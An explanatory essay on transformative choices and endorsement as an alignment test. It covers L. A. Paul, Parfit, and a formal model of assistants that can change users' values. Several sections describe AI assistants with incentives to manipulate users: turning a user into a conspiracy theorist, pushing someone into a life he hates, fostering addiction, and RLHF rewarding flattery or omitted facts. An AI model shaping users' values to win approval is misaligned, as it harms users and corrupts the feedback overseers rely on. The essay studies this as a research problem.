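# Transformative choices and endorsement by a person the decision itself changes

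## When a decision changes the person who will judge it

A transformative choice is a decision that changes what a person cares about, and so changes the standard by which they will later judge it. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Philosophers have mostly asked how anyone can choose rationally when the choice may change the values that guide it. The problem takes another form in work on artificial intelligence, where researchers and developers often judge a system's recommendation by whether the person who received it approves, or would approve after some thought. If following the recommendation changes the person's values, it may also produce the approval, which would then be poor evidence that the recommendation was right.

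### Endorsement as a test for AI decisions

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. One direct method is to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, and to train a system on their answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains why this breaks down for harder decisions. People reason with biases, they often lack the specialist knowledge a question requires (judging medical malpractice takes both medicine and law), and some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more thinking than a person can do. The paper nonetheless holds that a right answer exists in such cases, and suggests defining it as the answer the person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped to avoid them. Philosophers call this end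 point of reflection "reflective equilibrium".

Under the endorsement criterion, which turns that definition into a test, an AI decision beyond a person's own judgment is acceptable if the person would endorse it once someone had explained it. This person is called the evaluator. Several proposals contain a version of the test. *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* applies the test to AI systems that have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, which they should do with the sort of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its commercial Claude models to have, a user's reliance on the model is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. The document gives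 the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it.

The test works well when the person lacks only information. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example for debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. One system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. In another line of the debate, the first objects that Bali is too hot, and the second replies that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Each argument adds a fact about the world or the traveller, but the traveller's tastes do not change. The traveller should therefore give much the same verdict before the trip, with everything explained,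 as after coming home.

Even so, the paper raises doubts about whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for human beings. It cites Sugden's remark that a person is not a perfectly rational entity trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If that is right, removing a person's errors may not reveal a settled set of values. A decision that changes values makes the problem worse, because removing bias and adding knowledge correct the values a person already has, but don't determine which values to start from when the decision will replace some of them.

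### Learning a fact and coming to value something else

The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the term "transformative experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learnt without it. It is personally transformative if it changes central features of the person, such as core preferences, life goals or ways of moving through the world. A transformative experience in the full sense does both. In a passage quoted in *Experience Transformation and Imagination*, Paul writes that the person also gains new abilities to imagine and recognise experiences of that kind.

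L. A. Paul's main case is parenthood. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that before having a first child, nobody can know what being a parent will be like for them. Afterwards the parent knows, but has often rearranged preferences and plans around the child as well. Paul concludes from the missing knowledge that people who decide whether to have a child by projecting what it would be like do not choose rationally, whether they have the child or stay childless.

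Many philosophers reject the claim that people cannot know what a transformative experience is like before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's reply that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that a person with enough experience of that sort may already have gone through the transformation. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that people can estimate the value of an experience even if they cannot know what it is like. For example, if everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that nobody can describe, it is still reasonable to look.

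The mystery box is a good reply to the problem of missing knowledge, but it does not address the change of values. Looking into the box presumably leaves people's tastes unchanged, so their reports are useful to anyone who shares those tastes. When parents say they are glad they had children, though, they are judging by values that parenthood helped to form. A childless person could believe every such report, correctly predict their own later gladness, and still wonder why that gladness should count now.

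A rough way to tell a change in what someone knows from a change in what they value is to imagine giving the earlier self everything the later self knows. ("Earlier self" and "later self" mean one person with the values held before and after the decision. Some philosophers say that a big enough change literally produces a different person, but this distinction doesn't depend on that.) Suppose someone thinks little of family life because they expect it to be boring, then has a child and finds that it isn't. They still think boredom is bad, and the earlier self would have agreed with the new verdict given better information. Now suppose someone prizes solitude, correctly expects a child to end it, has the child, and no longer minds. The earlier self already had the facts, but the later self cares less about solitude.

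Actual cases mix new knowledge with new values, which makes retrospective endorsement (approval given after living with the results) hard to interpret. To the extent that parents approve because of something only experience could teach them, their approval deserves more weight than their earlier guesses. To the extent that they approve because their values changed, their approval shows only that their new values fit their lives. An AI system that collects user feedback receives the same high rating in both cases. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the related point that, for alignment in general, measuring preference satisfaction cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

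### Self-ratifying options

The problem has a simple formal statement. Let A be the set of options open to a person. For each option a in A, let u_a be the utility function the person has after taking a. It assigns a number to every option, including the ones the person passed up, and a higher number means that the person ranks the option higher. Write u_0 for the utility function the person has before choosing. Then option a is **self-ratifying** if

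u_a(a) ≥ u_a(b) for every option b in A.

In words: once the person has taken a, they rank no alternative above it.

If values never changed, u_a would be the same function as u_0 whatever the person did, so the earlier and later selves would judge the options the same way. The self-ratifying options would be those that rank highest under u_0. Barring ties, there would be only one, the option the person wanted at the start.

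When u_a varies with a, the preferences by which a person later judges their choice depend on which option they chose. An option is self-ratifying if the person who chooses it would not then prefer another. Out of n options, any number from none to n can be self-ratifying. No option is self-ratifying if the person would wish for another whatever they chose, as with someone who would miss the city after moving to the country and miss the country after staying in the city. Every option is self-ratifying if choosing it would make the person prefer it to the rest, and a test that requires only later endorsement then rules out none of them.

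Kanwal and Tran come close to this condition in their own formal account, which treats a person's preferences as evolving under an AI system's influence. They define "reflective endorsement" by the preferences the person holds at the end of the period under assessment. Dissatisfaction is high when the person, judging by those preferences, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and a system's policy is admissible only if this dissatisfaction stays within a tolerance. If the tolerance is zero and the only revisions are the options the person passed up, the requirement amounts to self-ratification. Kanwal and Tran add four other constraints, including a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. They acknowledge that any way of modelling the retrospective judgment carries moral commitments that need more study.

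### Mara and her assistant

Mara, a fictional lawyer, asks an AI assistant whether she should stay in her job (S), join a farming community (G), or rely on an AI companion for most of her social contact and daily decisions (D). In this example, the assistant can predict how each path would change her. The table shows, with invented numbers, how she would rate all three options out of 10 with her current values and with the values she would have after each choice.

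| Mara's values | Stay in the job (S) | Farming community (G) | AI companion (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| After S | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| After G | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| After D | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Whichever of S, G and D Mara chooses, she then ranks that option first, so all three are self-ratifying. An assistant that checks only whether she will endorse its advice after following it can therefore recommend any of them, including the companion, which she currently rates at 1. If the assistant's developer also sold AI companions, this check would not protect her from a recommendation that served the developer.

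Explaining everything to Mara in advance does not settle the matter. Suppose the assistant shows her the whole table, and she learns that she will rate D at 10 if she takes it. She might count this in favour of D, since it forecasts a life she will be very content with. She might also take it as a warning, much as she would if she heard that a drug makes everyone who takes it love the drug. The endorsement criterion does not decide between these reactions, because "the person would endorse it" does not specify which Mara is the evaluator.

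The action chosen by the agent in *Abstract approval-direction* depends on which Mara counts as the operator. The agent maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider action a good upon reflection, and the post notes that a formal version would need definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection". If the operator is Mara before the choice, the three values are 6, 4 and 1, so the agent picks S. If the operator is Mara as she would be after each option, the values are 7, 9 and 10, which reverses the ranking, so the agent picks D.

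Option D also tests Anthropic's standard for reliance. After D, Mara would wholeheartedly endorse her dependence on the companion, though today she would not. Under the constitution, Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and, when someone relies on it for emotional support, show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Those passages concern Mara's good, which may differ from what she endorses either now or after D.

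Staying in legal work also shifts Mara's values a little. After S, she rates the job at 7 instead of 6 and the farm at 3 instead of 4. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats inaction as a fallback that is usually safe when people disagree or when a decision might prove catastrophic. For Mara, inaction is option S, which changes her least but still produces an evaluator who approves of it.

D has the highest number in the table, 10, but calling it the best option for that reason assumes that Mara's later selves use the scale in the same way. Showing that all three options are self-ratifying doesn't require this assumption, because it only involves comparing numbers within a row, where one Mara with one set of values ranks three lives. Showing that D would satisfy her more than G does require it, because it involves comparing a 10 in one row with a 9 in another, and Mara after D may just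 give higher marks. If the numbers in her row were halved, to 1.5, 1 and 5, she would still rank the options as before and make all the same choices, and D would still be self-ratifying, but her 5 would be lower than the 7 that Mara gives S after staying in her job.

Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons between selves are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul's objection to assuming that they are meaningful, and cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that the comparisons are difficult. It also describes Richard Pettigrew's attempt to put the different utility functions on one scale, and notes wide agreement that some comparison is needed for future preferences to matter at all. Any argument about Mara that adds or compares numbers from different rows assumes a common scale.

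### Five answers

The problem predates AI assistants. Thaler and Sunstein defended "nudges", policies that steer people towards one choice while leaving the others open, by arguing that they help people choose what is best "as judged by themselves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simply consulting the future self's judgment no longer seems appropriate when the choice is transformative. A personal assistant makes the problem more serious because it can steer one person over a long period. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a modelling study from Google DeepMind, assumes that people are more likely to trust an assistant that fits their values closely, and that this trust makes the assistant more likely to shape those values.

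In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew uses the example of becoming a parent. His present values might lead him to remain childless, while the values he would have as a parent might lead him to endorse having the child. He asks which set of values should guide the choice, or whether something else should. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same question for AI systems, asking which moral preferences a system should follow if a person's preferences change significantly over time.

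There are five main answers. The first is to go by the values the person holds before the decision, which for Mara means the ratings 6, 4 and 1. This risks lock-in, which means holding people to the values they had at one moment. The second is to go by the values the person holds afterwards. The third is Pettigrew's own, that the person should decide on behalf of a collective of their past, present and future selves, giving weight to the values of each. The fourth is to look not at the ratings but at whether the change came about legitimately or whether, for example, the person merely adjusted to a poor set of options. The fifth drops endorsement as the test. On this view, Mara should ask which life would be good for her, whatever she comes to think of it, or choose in order to find out who she will become.

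## A formal model of an assistant that can change its user's values

To build an assistant on one of these answers, developers have to turn it into a quantity that a computer can maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such quantities in a mathematical model where the assistant's actions can change what the user wants. Its opening example is Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her habits might have horrified her at the start.

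### States, actions and evaluators

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts over a series of steps. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

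In most alignment work a single, fixed reward function stands for what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- S, the set of states of the world.
- Θ, the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they rate the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
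- A, the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step from s to s′ by action a.

Each θ represents a set of values the person might hold, and a single action can change both the world and the person's values. Any θ can be used to rate any step, including steps the person lived through with other values.

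A designer who treats the person's values as one more fact about the world, and writes a single reward function that takes them into account, still has to decide what reward to give a step that the earlier self hates and the later self loves. Using the rating the person gives at that moment is itself one of the disputed answers. The hard part is deciding how to score whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has done this, an ordinary MDP can reproduce the decision by storing the entire history in the state and giving the score as a reward at the end.

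### Ambiguity and influence

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step. A DR-MDP is **normatively ambiguous** if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach under some policy. Mara's choice is normatively ambiguous because her possible selves have different favourites.

Whether an assistant influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. The model uses a no-action baseline, in which the assistant does nothing at every step. The person's values may still change over time, and the baseline gives a probability for each path those values could take. A policy **influences** the person if it changes those probabilities. A way of scoring histories creates an **incentive to influence** if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

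Influence in this sense may be good or bad. Tutors and therapists influence people, and an AI system that does their work would be of little use if it didn't. The definition doesn't require intent. If developers rewarded an assistant for acting at random, and its random actions happened to change its users, this would count as an incentive to influence. Other researchers reserve the word "incentive" for cases where the agent gains by controlling the person's values. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because an accidental change can also do harm.

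### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them, and has his natural values if it did nothing, whatever he believed before. The table gives his ratings; those for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.

| Who is rating | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
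|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the assistant always to show it to him, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The two constant policies, always showing the material and never showing it, are also both self-ratifying, because each produces a Bob who prefers it to the other.

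Suppose Bob starts with his natural values and the assistant maximises real-time reward, the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step using the values he has then. Showing him conspiracy theories subtracts 100 from this sum at the first step, while Bob still has his natural values, and adds 100 at every later step.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
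| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| H | 10H | 100(H − 2) |

Changing Bob becomes optimal at a horizon of three steps. Plans that mix the two actions never beat the better of the two constant plans.

If Bob's final values are used to rate every step, the assistant has reason to change him even at a horizon of one step. Doing nothing leaves a natural Bob, who rates that step at 10, while showing him a conspiracy theory produces a Bob who rates that step at 100. The sum does not include the objection Bob had before the step.

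Using Bob's initial values to evaluate everything protects him if those values are his natural ones. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the assistant will lock him in: it will keep showing him conspiracy material, and if he came to his senses by chance, it would try to change him back. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because he will give the same answer if the assistant has kept him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues expect a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them.

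A defender of real-time reward who says that Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist, if the numbers are right, must assume that the two Bobs rate outcomes on a common scale. A second example in the paper shows why this assumption matters. A person rates inaction at 5 and some action at 0. After the action, they would rate inaction at 25 and the action at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over two or more steps an assistant maximising real-time reward takes the action at every step except the last, because it keeps the person in the state where they give higher ratings. The defender could also say that if natural Bob minded so much, his −100 should grow with the number of years at stake, but then the other Bob could raise his numbers in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

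### Parfit's reluctant poet

An assistant can gain from changing people even if it ignores their later values altogether. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

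An assistant that serves Derek's initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Once he is a poet, Derek rates this life at −10 per step, but his new ratings don't affect what the assistant does. Although the assistant counts only his initial values, it has an incentive to replace them, because living the life he initially wants destroys those values. The −10 is arbitrary, and one can build similar cases in which the later self is as miserable as one likes. An assistant that maximised real-time reward would leave Derek alone, but an assistant following the same rule turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

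When the final Derek judges, the optimal policy pushes him to write at every step except the last. Presumably this works because a Derek who has stopped writing wants to be a poet again, and so rates the time he spent writing highly, even though he hated it then.

### Eight ways to score a life

The table sets out all eight rules. Carroll and colleagues proposed the constrained rule and ParetoUD, and found rough counterparts of the others in earlier work.

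| Rule | What the assistant aims for | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest sum of the ratings the person gives to each step at the time | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Often pays for turning people into more generous raters |
| Final reward | The highest sum of the ratings that the person at the end gives to every step | People's judgment tends to improve with time | Ignores all earlier selves, so it gives free rein to shaping the last one |
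| Initial reward | The highest sum of the ratings that the person at the start gives to every step | If later values don't count, there should be no gain in changing them | Lock-in; can still change the person, and make them miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The highest sum of ratings by the selves the person would have had under the no-action baseline, weighted by their probability | Lets people develop without counting values the assistant produced | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone; still makes Derek a poet |
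| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time reward among policies that leave the development of the person's values exactly as in the baseline | Rules out influence completely | Rules out good influence too; may allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The highest rating now for the next step alone | An assistant that ignores the future can't invest in changing people | Some influence pays at once; the assistant is less capable |
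| Privileged reward | The highest sum of ratings by one evaluator, chosen as the correct one | If one set of values is right, use it | Someone has to choose; can still move the person away from those values |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible evaluator rates at least as high as doing nothing, and that cannot be improved for one evaluator without leaving the unanimous set or making another worse off | Improve on the assistant's absence without harming any self | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

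When Bob and Derek start with their original values, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, and they do so by permitting very little. This comparison excludes privileged reward, because its result depends entirely on who chooses the privileged reward.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". The rule resembles a condition in game theory that nobody should do worse by taking part in a deal than by staying out of it. It also generalises Pettigrew's proposed test for nudges, under which people should agree, both before and after a nudge, that it was beneficial. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor into either career or do nothing. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's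 possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to persuade Taylor into either career. The rule doesn't determine which, and it doesn't require a common scale for comparing the preferences of different selves.

Unanimity is a strict requirement because it gives every evaluator a veto. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, and Mara's present self vetoes everything except staying in her job. Selves who may never exist also have a veto, since the definition covers every evaluator that some policy could produce. If an assistant could persuade Taylor to value indecision above all, that possible Taylor would block both careers, even if the assistant had no plan to do so. The rule may therefore allow an assistant to do less if it is better able to change people.

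### Why changing the horizon does not help

Since changing Bob takes three steps to pay off, a designer might simply make the assistant look less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 supports this idea by showing what happens over long horizons. It covers cases with finitely many states and actions where:

- the person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first;
- the results of actions involve no chance;
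- the person reaches the second cognitive state only if the assistant takes a particular action in a state of the world that it can reach;
- the person can never go back.

Once the person has changed, some policy may earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step than the best available to an assistant that never changes the person. If the difference is more than some positive amount ε, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward change the person.

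The proof relies on the assistant being penalized only once for changing the person. However much the person hates being changed, the penalty is finite, while the gain keeps growing and over h steps eventually exceeds ε times h. The theorem does not apply to Bob's case, because he returns to his natural values whenever the assistant does nothing. If his change were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply. It is enough that the changed person gives higher ratings, whether or not the new values are better.

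A short horizon brings other problems. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because clickbait earns a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later. A recommender with a longer horizon can account for that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it could also learn to make its users addicted, which takes many steps.

Lengthening the horizon can also make influence optimal and then suboptimal again. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. In another case, it is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one. They don't expect such cases to be common, but the examples show that no general rule about the horizon can be safe.

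It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, using a prediction of how long the user will keep watching in that session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results and its predictions become accurate enough, it will arrive at the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session, even though it seems to optimize only one step ahead.

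### Which rule do current training methods follow?

Carroll and colleagues match existing training methods to their rules by asking who gives the ratings, and when. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) usually count clicks or other signs of engagement as reward. Users click according to what they want at the time, so these systems resemble real-time reward. If developers learn a user's preferences once and then train an assistant on them over long simulated conversations, the method resembles initial reward. So does inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from watching them act, as long as giving the demonstrations doesn't change what they want.

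The most important case for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Carroll and colleagues interpret it as close to final reward. Developers ask annotators to compare answers, and the annotators judge each answer after reading all of it, when it may already have changed their views. A model can therefore earn higher ratings through flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts.

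This reading treats each token (a word or part of a word) as one step and assumes that annotators return to the same frame of mind before each new answer. Carroll and colleagues concede that it stretches the idea of preference change. If a step is a whole turn of the conversation, the same training looks like myopic reward, because the model learns to maximise only the rating of its next answer. Kanwal and Tran summarise the result as showing that RLHF favours "later or retrospective evaluations", which describes only the first reading.

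All the matches also depend on idealised assumptions. The system must be able to identify the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, people in the same cognitive state must change in the same ways, and training must cover the range of people and situations the system will meet. When these assumptions fail, the learned reward function blends the ratings of different people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues compare this blend to a privileged evaluator, though nobody has chosen it.

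Final reward therefore helps show what RLHF could reward, but it is poor evidence that RLHF trains models to change their users' core values. Annotators often rate conversations they took no part in, so the model's direct incentive is to sway the annotator rather than the user. RLHF would match final reward more closely if users rated their own long conversations at the end, a variant that Carroll and colleagues describe as a possibility. Whether deployed systems do shift their users' values is a separate, empirical question.

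### The same numbers for a good change and a bad one

The appendix supplies the numbers missing from Bob's example in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it to.

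Apart from the names, this case is formally identical to Bob's. Any rule that uses only the states, ratings and transitions must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't permit the nudge without also permitting the conspiracy theories. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other assistant to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it. They don't claim that the nudge is clearly right, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left alone.

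One objection is that the description leaves out relevant facts. Bob's new beliefs are presumably false, for instance, and Diana may have hired the trainer because she knows what she is like when tired. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but doubt that anyone could elicit every relevant fact from people and include it in the ratings. Still, their example proves only that no formula based solely on how much each self approves can distinguish Bob from Diana, and a rule that also took into account how each change came about, or whether it was good for the person, might do so.

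Carroll and colleagues therefore think designers must either require unanimity and accept that the assistant will often do nothing, or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a friend's changing selves.

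### Limits of the model

The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change them. In practice, a designer would have to learn this from data. *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly finds that the available technical remedies depend on knowing how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the disagreement between selves remains even when the designer has all the facts about them. This argument is fair for their negative results but less reassuring for ParetoUD, because a designer who overlooks one possible self can't know whether the agreement is unanimous.

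A cognitive state also includes more than values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person at that time, and such methods pick up moods, biases and mistaken beliefs along with preferences. A change in θ may therefore mean only that the person has learnt a fact. They think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function, but the model doesn't distinguish learning something from coming to value something else, so that distinction has to be drawn outside it.

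The no-action baseline is also hard to define. Researchers studying how social media platforms amplify content have compared them with a chronological feed, random recommendations, and no platform at all. A feed may count as influencing its users relative to one of these baselines but not another. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. It is not obvious what "doing nothing" would be for a personal assistant that someone consults every day.

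The model also mostly leaves out evaluators whom no policy could produce, such as the fully informed and unbiased person whose verdict the endorsement criterion relies on. Such a person could serve as the privileged evaluator, but a designer could not consult them. The model covers only one person at a time, whereas Tomašev and colleagues study how assistants affect values across a population.

Finally, the reward functions rate actions and their effects on the world, but not the move from one set of values to another. Natural Bob can give a low rating to being shown conspiracy theories, but he can't say that he would happily read them if they didn't change him, or that he would accept the change if he came to it through his own research. These are meta-preferences, preferences about one's own preferences and how they may change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions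 rate such changes directly could help capture personal autonomy and the difference between legitimate and illegitimate influence.

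## Judging by the values held before the change

The first of the five answers is to judge a decision by the values the person holds before it. For Mara, this means staying in her job (S) rather than joining the farming community (G) or relying on the AI companion (D), whatever she would think after G or D.

There are good reasons to judge by the present Mara's values. She is the one asking for advice, and only she can consent to what follows, since her possible later selves don't exist yet and at most one of them ever will. Her judgment is also independent of the decision, because the option she is considering didn't shape her current values. And because the method uses only one row of the table, it needs no common scale. If the maker found a way to raise Mara's later rating of the companion from 10 to 100, an assistant that went by her present values would be no more likely to recommend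 it.

### Ulysses and the young Russian

People sometimes act in advance to make their earlier values prevail. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, but their song would take away his reason and lure him to his death. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Economists call it precommitment when a person restricts their own future choices because they expect to want something else. Patients do something similar when they write advance directives, which set out the treatment they want if they lose the capacity to decide.

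The song clouds Ulysses's judgment, so his case is not a clean test of the earlier self's authority. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case without that feature. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks as only his later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

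Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's begging because addiction clouds judgment. But most people believe that someone who is thinking clearly can always waive a promise made to them. So if the Russian is thinking clearly, his wife can consider herself bound only if the man now asking is in some sense not the man she promised. Parfit thinks there is such a sense. On his view, what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and these can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of two successive selves. The wife is then like someone who promised to help a friend's children before the friend died, and nobody is left who could release her.

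Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning also counts against enforcing the document and the promise. Parfit also holds that one self cannot bind another by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was signing away somebody else's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years as well, so the promise may not bind her either. Beck even suggests that if her husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is his widow, whereas the document requires the consent of a wife. More seriously, he argues that the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and other traits, so he should keep some of his right to release her.

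Parfit claimed only that his view of identity makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right. But Beck's objection creates a dilemma. If the young man is close enough to the older one to give away the older man's land, the older one seems close enough to waive the promise. The argument for going by earlier values can do without the claim that the two are different people, but it then needs another reason to ignore a later self who is thinking clearly.

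Dementia combines the two cases, because the illness impairs judgment and often changes preferences. The patient is not legally competent to change an advance directive, so other people must decide whether to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the transformation is real, holding patients to their old preferences is like holding them to someone else's.

An AI assistant could keep the promise the Russian asked of his wife more reliably than she could. Carroll and colleagues point out that an assistant, unlike a human, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person can't switch it off. This would have helped Ulysses, who wanted to be held to his earlier decision, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who changed their mind for a good reason.

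### What the earlier self does not know

One objection is that the earlier self chooses in ignorance. Mara gives the farm a 4 but has never lived on one. A defender can answer that her ignorance is a reason to inform her but not to replace her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports this reply by arguing that when preferences change through drift, an act of will or transformation, rather than through learning or reasoning, the new ones are in no sense better informed than the old. An assistant could therefore correct Mara's beliefs about farm life and then ask her to rate the farm again by her existing values.

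The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons besides Harman's to think that she could learn a good deal in advance. Sharadin argues that people can draw on the parts of a new life they already know. A prospective parent, for example, may have been short of sleep and money before. Zimmerman and Ullman modelled how people judge unfamiliar options from the nearest familiar ones, much as someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what a yellow one is like. McKinnon adds that an alternative can be bad enough to decide the choice. Many trans people suffer severe depression before transitioning. In such a case, a person's earlier values favour transitioning, and choosing it can be rational even if they don't know exactly what it will be like.

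Moss gives a reason for caution that applies even to an assistant with a lot of data. Suppose 50% of all women who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Similarly, Mara's assistant might have records of thousands of lawyers who moved to farms and still not know which group Mara resembles.

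Nobody who goes through a transformative experience ever has the new knowledge together with the old values. So the assistant would have to estimate what the earlier Mara would say if she were fully informed, and could never check the estimate by asking her.

### Growth that the earlier self does not want

Another objection is that this approach would rule out education, therapy and moral growth, which all aim to change what people care about. The objection is too broad, because students and clients usually want to change, and judging by earlier values permits a change that the earlier self wants. They have what Callard calls "proleptic reasons", which are provisional reasons for pursuing something whose value one can't yet fully grasp, as when someone takes up wine tasting to learn to appreciate wine.

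Education can also change people in ways that don't count as growth. Morton observes that students may enter elite universities with no wish to preserve the elite's position and graduate with an interest in protecting it. A first-year student who foresaw this change might object to it for the same reason as the young Russian.

The objection is much stronger when people don't want the growth they need. Suppose a second young Russian despises the peasants and fears that age will make him more generous, so he signs a document that keeps the land in his family and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. His arrangement has the same form as the socialist's. Anyone who thinks that the socialist's wife should keep her promise and the second man's wife should break hers is judging by the ideals themselves rather than by which came first. The wording of Parfit's example may encourage readers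 to do this. In the 1973 version, the young man calls the person he may become "his later self", but in the 1984 version, which Beck quotes, he says "his corrupted later self".

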